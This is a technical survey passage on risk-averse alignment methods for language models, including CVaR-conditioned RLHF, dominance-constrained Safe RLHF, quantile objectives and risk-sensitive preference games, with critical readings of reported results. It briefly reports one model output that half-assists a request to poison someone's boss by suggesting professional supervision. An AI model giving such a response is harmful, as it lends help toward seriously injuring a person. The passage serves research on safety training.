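RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each α. Liu and colleagues avoid this in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* by training one model that takes α as an input. For each prompt, training draws α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and generates 32 responses. Each response's score G is its reward minus the KL penalty, β·log(π/π_ref). The objective is the CVaR of G within each prompt, averaged over prompts and risk levels.

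A small network predicts the threshold t from the prompt and α. Each response moves the threshold by an amount proportional to

1 − 1/α if G ≤ t, and 1 otherwise

At α = 0.2, each response that scores below the threshold t lowers t by 4 units, and each one that scores above it raises t by 1. These changes balance when one response in five scores below t, so t is then the 0.2-quantile of the scores.

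The policy gradient is the CVaR gradient with one extra term. After subtracting a constant that doesn't change the average, the weight on ∇log π is

−(t − G + β)/α if G ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The extra β appears because the score includes the KL penalty. Making a response less likely reduces its penalty and so raises its score.

The researchers make the model depend on the risk level α by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers and using another network to mix them according to α. This increases Pythia-70M's parameter count by about 1%. It worked better than writing α into the prompt. The researchers also prove that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this may not be the best policy.

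Liu and colleagues tested the models at risk levels not used in training. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α, which is 13 responses at α = 0.2. The next table shows CVaR on movie reviews with Pythia-70M, where the score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. Each of the first five rows shows a separate RA-RLHF model trained at a single risk level.

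| Training | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| α = 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| One model with α as input | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises CVaR at level 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowers CVaR at level 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.79. This trade-off is expected, but the evidence for the loss is weak. Standard deviations across the five training runs are about 0.25, so the gain is a little over two standard errors and the loss is less than one. The toxicity and harmfulness tasks showed no sign of a trade-off between these two models, since the one trained at 0.1 also did better at level 0.8.

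The single model nearly matched RA-RLHF models trained specifically for each test level. Changing its input α also had the intended effect. On the harmfulness task, raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered CVaR at 0.2 from 8.55 to 6.12. When a user asked how to poison their boss, the model refused at α = 0.2. At α = 0.8, its response described the idea as illegal, then added that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt.

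Liu and colleagues' algorithm beat RA-RLHF in most cases when they applied it at one risk level at a time. They suggest that RA-RLHF's selection of the worst samples is less effective than their gradient. RA-RLHF may also have done worse because it trains on the tail across prompts, while the test measures the tail within each prompt.

The paper repeats the tests on Pythia-2.8B and, for harmfulness only, on Llama-3.1-8B. The conclusions are the same, but the numbers are suspiciously regular. For the fixed-α models, all 20 results on each task are higher with Pythia-2.8B than with Pythia-70M by exactly the same amount: 0.05 on harmfulness, 0.01 on movie reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. With Llama, 18 of the 20 harmfulness results are 0.11 higher than with Pythia-70M, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separate training runs of different models should not produce such uniform gaps. Without an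 explanation, the results for larger models don't count as independent confirmation, and the Pythia-70M results deserve more caution too.

A user or developer still has to choose α. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for this, and they recommend that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range.

### Replacing a limit on average harm

CVaR training applies caution to the same score that measures quality. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. It fits a reward model to judgments of helpfulness and a cost model to judgments of harm, then solves

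maximize E[reward] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[cost] ≤ τ

Since very safe responses can offset terrible ones in an average, Chittepu and colleagues replace this limit with a condition on the whole cost distribution in a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). Ideally, the new model's cost would be at most the reference model's cost at every quantile, which is first-order stochastic dominance. Since that is hard to optimize, RAD uses a surrogate. With Q(u) for the u-quantile of cost, where high values are bad, it requires

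∫₀¹ (Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u))⁺ du ≥ κ

The integral adds up the improvements over all quantiles. Quantiles that get worse count as zero, so the condition doesn't guarantee dominance, as the paper acknowledges.

For example, suppose the reference model's cost is always 0. A new model has a cost of −20 in 90% of responses and 1,000 in the rest. The surrogate is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies RAD's minimum of κ = 10. But the average cost has risen to 82, which Safe RLHF's limit would forbid. Restricting the opposite integral, which adds up the cost increases at the quantiles that got worse, would rule this out. If that integral were zero, the new model would dominate the reference model.

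A designer can multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight φ(u) that emphasizes high costs. This connects the surrogate to spectral risk measures:

reduction in spectral risk = weighted improvements − weighted deteriorations

RAD sets a minimum only for the improvements, so it guarantees that the risk falls by κ only if no quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that deteriorations typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not enforce this. With CVaR weights, the same problem can occur within the tail, where moderately bad responses may improve while the worst ones deteriorate.

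RAD trains the model by sampling responses, calculating the quantiles of their costs and comparing these with the reference model's. It treats the sum of improvements as an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another with as little movement as possible, and smooths the problem so that it has a usable gradient. Each response gets a bonus for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, so low-cost responses get the most. The exact derivative of a quantile also divides by the density of costs at that quantile. RAD's formula omits this division, so sparse tails have less influence than they would under the exact gradient.

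Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the BeaverTails dataset with seven weightings and three random seeds. The cost model rated 55% of responses as safe after supervised fine-tuning and 93% after Safe RLHF. The next table compares RAD with Safe RLHF. Positive numbers in the middle columns mean that RAD lowered the cost. Only the signs of these numbers can be compared between rows, because the weights are not normalized. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests absent from training.

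| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Reduction in the weighted risk | Reduction in average cost | HarmBench wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92 ± 5% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% and 40% |
| VaR at the 90th percentile | 88 ± 10% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | 40% and 32% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 29% and 25% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | 34% and 29% |
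| Wang (from insurance) | 96% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 25% and 26% |
| Power | 96 ± 1% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 30% and 21% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 28% and 20% |

The CVaR version gave the clearest result, lowering the cost of the worst tenth of responses but raising the average cost, as a tail criterion should when the two conflict. It also beat Safe RLHF less often on helpfulness. The VaR and linear versions did not improve even the measures they were meant to control.

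RAD with uniform weights is a better baseline than Safe RLHF because it differs from the other versions of RAD only in the weighting, while Safe RLHF uses a different training algorithm, PPO. The two produced about the same share of safe responses, so the higher shares for most of the tail-weighted versions probably come from the weights. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions have the most convincing leads over Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version's lead of 4 points is smaller than the variation between seeds.

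### How many samples a tail needs

Papers on risk-averse fine-tuning usually cite rare, severe harms as their motivation, but these experiments study fairly common failures. The smallest α in any of them is 0.1. At α = 0.2, a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 responses makes up only 0.5% of the tail.

Testing much smaller tails takes a lot of data. At α = 0.01, 1,000 samples leave 10 in the tail. Suppose a model returns −100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at 0.01 is −50. A test with 1,000 samples will contain 5 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the estimated CVaR has a standard error of 22. Cutting the standard error to 5 takes about 20,000 samples.

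Even if 1,000 samples contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the CVaR at 0.01 could be as low as −30 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues use 64 responses per prompt, so about half the time they will miss a failure that has a 1% chance of occurring on a given prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a precise estimate of the average within-prompt CVaR, but it doesn't show which prompts are dangerous.

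In all three sets of experiments, the classifier or cost model that supplied the training signal also scored the outputs for the main results. If that model fails to detect a kind of harm, the harmful responses never enter the tail in training or testing, however many samples are drawn. CVaR can also magnify the scoring errors that do affect the tail. Liu and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues partly address this by using separate language models as judges, but none of the experiments includes human ratings of the final outputs. Most of the results also come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the methods work on the much larger models that people use.

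### Caution at inference time

A designer can also reduce tail risk without retraining the model. DARC does this by choosing among several responses. Prompt Risk Control, which Liu and colleagues describe as complementary, instead chooses among prompts, using statistical upper bounds on risk measures such as CVaR.

Choosing among several responses works well if failures are random. If each response fails independently with probability 0.05 and the scorer recognizes every failure, choosing among four candidates fails only about 6 times in a million. But if the model always fails on the same 5% of prompts, every candidate for those prompts is bad and the failure rate stays at 5%. Fixing those failures requires changing the model or letting it decline to answer.

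## Risk-averse criteria that need no numerical reward

CVaR averages the rewards of the worst outcomes, and preference labels often determine those rewards poorly. A designer can avoid relying on numerical rewards by maximizing a low quantile, which requires only a ranking of outcomes, or by applying CVaR to win probabilities.

### Maximizing a low quantile

A quantile depends only on which outcomes are better than which, so VaR rankings survive even when the link function is unknown. Gilbert and Weng use this to train an agent without any numerical reward. They start from a list of possible end states, ordered from worst to best. For a delivery robot, the list might be a crash, a late delivery and a delivery on time. They define two quantiles:

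- The lower α-quantile is the worst end state g for which the probability of ending at g or worse is at least α. This is VaR.
- The upper α-quantile is the best end state g for which the probability of ending at g or better is at least 1 − α.

The lower and upper quantiles can differ when outcomes are discrete. If the robot's three end states, ordered from worst to best, have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the lower 0.5-quantile is a crash and the upper one is a late delivery. With numerical rewards, a designer could take the midpoint, but an order alone doesn't define one, so the designer has to choose either the lower or the upper quantile.

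To find the best policy for the upper quantile, the designer fixes a threshold g and gives a reward of 1 to every run that ends at g or better, and 0 to the rest. The expected reward is then the probability of reaching the threshold, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize. If the highest achievable probability is at least 1 − α, the designer tries a better end state as the threshold, and otherwise a worse one. For example, if the robot can deliver on time in at most 85% of runs and can avoid a crash in 99%, the best achievable quantile at α = 0.1 is a late delivery, because the target is 90%.

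CVaR training also searches over a threshold, but its inner problem measures how far each run falls short of that threshold, while the inner problem here only counts the runs that miss it. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) develops the same reduction for numerical rewards.

When the transition probabilities are known, a binary search finds the threshold quickly. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) show in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* that with 1,000 distinguishable outcomes, the search requires solving only 10 planning problems. If an outcome depends on the whole run, the planner has to track what the agent has accumulated so far as well as its current state.

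Gilbert and colleagues prove that, to optimize the lower quantile, a planner should maximize the chance of doing better than the outcome just below the optimal quantile. For example, if one policy reaches the worst and best of three outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and another reaches the middle outcome with probability 0.6 and the best with probability 0.4, the second policy has the better lower 0.5-quantile, the middle outcome. The outcome just below it is the worst one, and the second policy always does better than that, while the first does so only half the time. A planner that maximized the chance of doing better than the middle outcome would wrongly pick the first policy (50% versus 40%).

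Their experiments used numerical rewards for simplicity and mostly measured computing time. In one random problem with 100 states, they compared a policy optimized for the mean with one optimized for the 0.1-quantile. The first had only a low probability of a high reward, while the second maximized the reward level reached in at least 90% of runs.

### Learning the threshold and the policy together

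If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn the policy and the threshold together. Gilbert and Weng's QQ-learning combines Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, with a slowly moving threshold θ. At step n, θ rises by 1/n if the estimated probability of meeting it is at least 1 − α, and falls by 1/n otherwise. Q-learning's step sizes shrink more slowly than 1/n, so the threshold is nearly constant while the action values adjust.

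The threshold θ can lie between two end states. At θ = 4.5, the fourth state scores 0.5 and every better state scores 1. This causes no problem, because a policy that averages at least 0.7 on this scale must still reach the fourth state or better in at least 70% of runs.

Gilbert and Weng tested the algorithm on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* The contestant faces up to 15 questions and can walk away with the current winnings at any point. A wrong answer loses everything except the amount guaranteed after question 5 or 10. The contestant can use each of three lifelines once. At α = 0.3, the estimated probability of meeting the threshold settled near the target of 70%, and θ near 4. The agent's actual success rate stayed slightly lower because it still took random actions 1% of the time.

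The experiment used no human raters because everyone agrees on the order of cash prizes. Raters could compare each run with a reference trajectory at the threshold, but their mistakes would bias the search. If raters choose wrongly in 10% of comparisons, a policy that beats the reference in 90% of runs wins only 82% of labels. An algorithm that required it to win 90% of labels would keep lowering the threshold until almost every run beat the reference. Collecting several labels per run and taking the majority vote would reduce this bias.

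### Faults of the quantile

The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose two policies each return 10 in 95% of runs. In the remaining 5%, one returns 0 and the other −200. At α = 0.1, both have a VaR of 10, but their CVaRs are 5 and −95.

Maximizing the chance of reaching a threshold can make an agent accept a high risk of disaster. With a threshold of 10, a guaranteed return of 9 counts as a failure, so the agent prefers a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of −200.

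VaR can also jump when a probability barely changes. If a policy returns −200 with probability 0.099 and 10 otherwise, its VaR at 0.1 is 10. If that probability rises to 0.101, VaR falls to −200, while CVaR moves only from −197.9 to −200. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) identifies this as a problem for agents that estimate transition probabilities, and proposes a smoothed quantile.

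The same paper proves that calculating a quantile of the total reward is PP-hard, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when the policy is fixed and there are only two states and one action. With so few states, the difficulty must come from the number of possible reward totals, and using a short list of ordered end states avoids that difficulty. Recent learning methods, such as those in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) and *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025), use numerical rewards, so they don't have this advantage.

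Like static CVaR, the quantile is inconsistent over time. Take the earlier two-step problem, where the agent receives 0 or 6 and then chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 10. At α = 0.5, the best plan is to gamble after a 0 and take the sure 4 after a 6. Its total is 10 in three quarters of runs, so its VaR is 10. But once the agent has received a 0, the gamble has a VaR of 0 and the sure 4 has a VaR of 4. An agent that recalculated at that point would take the sure 4, which would lower its overall VaR to 4. Gilbert and Weng solve this by choosing a policy at the start and keeping to it.

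### Nash learning from human feedback

Win probabilities offer a different way to avoid rewards. Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, then looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

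maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game in which each player chooses a policy and the two win rates add up to 100%. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching to another policy. Since an opponent can always copy a policy, no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, and the equilibrium policy guarantees exactly 50%. An equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic, because policies can randomize.

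In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer response Y to X, 35% prefer X to Z, and 35% prefer Z to Y. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A reward model scores X slightly above the others, so a policy that maximizes reward always gives X. The equilibrium gives X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30% of the time. A small change in the group sizes changes the equilibrium only slightly, but it can make the reward-maximizing policy switch completely to another response.

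Adding the usual KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The Nash-MD algorithm approaches it by repeatedly improving the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the strength of the penalty. The algorithm doesn't need to store earlier policies, which would take a lot of memory for large language models.

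On a summarization task judged by the language model PaLM 2, the best version of Nash-MD beat an ordinary RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. A model trained only against itself won 48.9%, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that the RLHF model learned from a reward model while the others learned from a preference model, so the test can't show which approach is better.

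### Applying CVaR to win probabilities

Nash learning still averages over opponents. Suppose one response wins 60% of comparisons against every opponent, while another wins 90% against three fifths of the opponents and 15% against the rest. The second response also wins 60% on average, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%.

| Risk level α | CVaR of the even response | CVaR of the uneven response |
|---|---|---|
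| 0.25 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

At α = 0.5, the uneven response's tail contains all of the 15% matchups and a sixth of the 90% matchups. Horwitz and colleagues use such tail averages in what they call risk-sensitive preference games. They replace the average win probability of a response y with

v(y) = CVaR_α[P(y preferred to y″)], with y″ drawn from the opponent's policy

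A higher win probability is better, so CVaR here averages the lower tail. It rises when win probabilities rise, and if they all rise by c, it rises by c. The paper's printed axioms contradict each other, because one makes the risk measure fall when outcomes improve and another makes it rise by c when every outcome improves by c. The proofs for the game use the lower tail, but a later bound on sample size uses the upper tail.

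The framework allows caution about four sources of variation:

| Source | What a tail criterion emphasizes | Does it change the equilibrium for a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompts with the largest training loss | No |
| Response pairs sampled in training | Pairs with the largest training loss | No |
| Groups, such as annotators or types of harm | Groups least likely to prefer the response | Yes |
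| Opponents | Opponents most likely to beat the response | Yes |

Caution about prompts still matters if the model can't fit every prompt well. But a large training loss on a prompt means that the policy is far from its target there, not necessarily that its answers are harmful. Horwitz and colleagues focus on opponents.

The adjusted win probabilities enter the loss of an existing method, identity preference optimization (IPO). For responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the loss is

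(h − [v(y) − v(y′)]/β)², where h = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)]

With ordinary averages, the two responses in the example have the same score, so the target for h is zero. With CVaR at α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the target is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.1 = 3. Training therefore pushes the ratio of the even response's probability to the uneven one's toward e³ ≈ 20 times its value under the reference model.

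### Why self-play still works

In the ordinary game, both players face the same problem, so engineers can train one model against itself. CVaR seems to break this symmetry. Suppose a matchup gives the first player a win probability of 0 or 1 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, both players have a CVaR of 0, so their scores no longer add up to one.

The shift property restores the symmetry. The second player wants to keep the first player's win probability low, so that player's payoff is minus this probability. That equals the second player's own win probability minus one. By the shift property, its CVaR is also the CVaR of the player's own win probability minus one. Against the same opponents, both players thus score every response identically except for a constant, which doesn't affect the choice between responses. The equilibrium has the same form for both:

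π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(v(y)/β), with v calculated against π itself

The argument requires both players to use the same risk measure. Horwitz and colleagues also assume that the equilibrium is unique, which their convergence analysis establishes only when the effect of the risk measure is small enough relative to β. In that range, an algorithm that looks one step ahead before each update converges to the equilibrium. With stronger risk aversion, training can cycle instead of converging.

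Estimating v also requires sampling several opponents. At α = 0.5, the estimate for the uneven response averages 60% with one sampled opponent, 42% with two and 34% with eight, while the true value is 30%. Horwitz and colleagues propose a running correction for this kind of bias. They treat the CVaR estimate as unbiased, which is true only if the threshold is fixed in advance rather than fitted to the same sample.

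### Results of risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harm. They tested it against five versions of the starting model with different amounts of randomness and three models from other families. A response counted as a win only if a judge model preferred it and a cost model rated it safer.

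The table shows the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, using 100 prompts of each type. In the conflict prompts, the more helpful response was not the safer one. The entropic value is DARC's smooth alternative to CVaR, and λ is the degree of caution.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 33.8 ± 9.7% | 57.2 ± 5.7% | 50.8 ± 7.0% |
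| CVaR at 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1% | 37.2 ± 8.9% | 56.5 ± 5.6% | 49.4 ± 8.1% |
| CVaR at 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6% | 34.2 ± 9.0% | 56.8 ± 5.4% | 48.6 ± 8.7% |
| Entropic, λ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5% | 37.1 ± 8.6% | 54.8 ± 6.3% | 48.8 ± 6.3% |
| Entropic, λ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 40.3 ± 8.9% | 60.9 ± 4.8% | 53.6 ± 7.1% |

Only the entropic version with λ = 10 beat ordinary training on all four types of prompt, although Horwitz and colleagues call the results unambiguous. Both CVaR versions were slightly worse on the two harm sets, and most of the differences are small compared with the stated variation. On the worst quarter of prompts, the ordinary model did better than a risk-averse one in 7 of the 20 comparisons.

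In a separate comparison on random prompts, the entropic model with λ = 10 beat the starting model 82.2% of the time. The paper reports safety gains of 1–3 points over ordinary training, without reducing how often the judge preferred the responses.

Some of the gain may also come from extra samples rather than from the risk measure. The tables label the ordinary models "k = 1", apparently the number of opponents sampled for each update, and a risk measure needs more than one. The tail is taken over opponents in training but over prompts in testing, so the results don't directly show whether the models became better against their toughest opponents.

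### A tail of win probabilities and a tail of rewards

A CVaR of 30% at α = 0.5 means that a response wins at least 30% of comparisons, on average, against any half of its opponents. This limits how often the response loses, but not how much harm it does. If raters reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake as often as one with a dangerous drug dose, both get the same score. CVaR computed on rewards would distinguish them, provided the reward model had learned that the dangerous dose is worse.

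The objective also still averages over the policy's own responses. If a policy gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time, replacing that answer with a perfect one raises the policy's score against a given opponent by at most one percentage point, because v lies between 0 and 1. Risk aversion about opponents therefore does little to rule out policies that usually win but occasionally produce catastrophic outputs, which Horwitz and colleagues use to motivate their method.

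If the Bradley–Terry model holds, being risk-averse about opponents can't change how two responses rank. The response with the higher reward is more likely to win against every opponent, so its win probability has a higher CVaR. The even and uneven responses can have the same average win probability only because no single score per response explains their results.

Applying CVaR to groups of people is more useful, because win probabilities put everyone on the same scale. In the earlier example of a chatbot that advises students, mentioning a grant lowers reward by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group prefers mentioning the grant 27% of the time, and the second group almost always does. Leaving it out has the higher average win probability, 58% versus 42%. But its CVaR across people at α = 0.2 is almost 0%, compared with 27%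 for mentioning the grant, so mentioning it is better under the tail criterion. Unlike CVaR of rewards, this comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point for each group. However, it requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it is still largely insensitive to the size of the benefit. A gain of 5 units instead of 10 would lower the second group's win probability only from nearly 100% to 99.3%.
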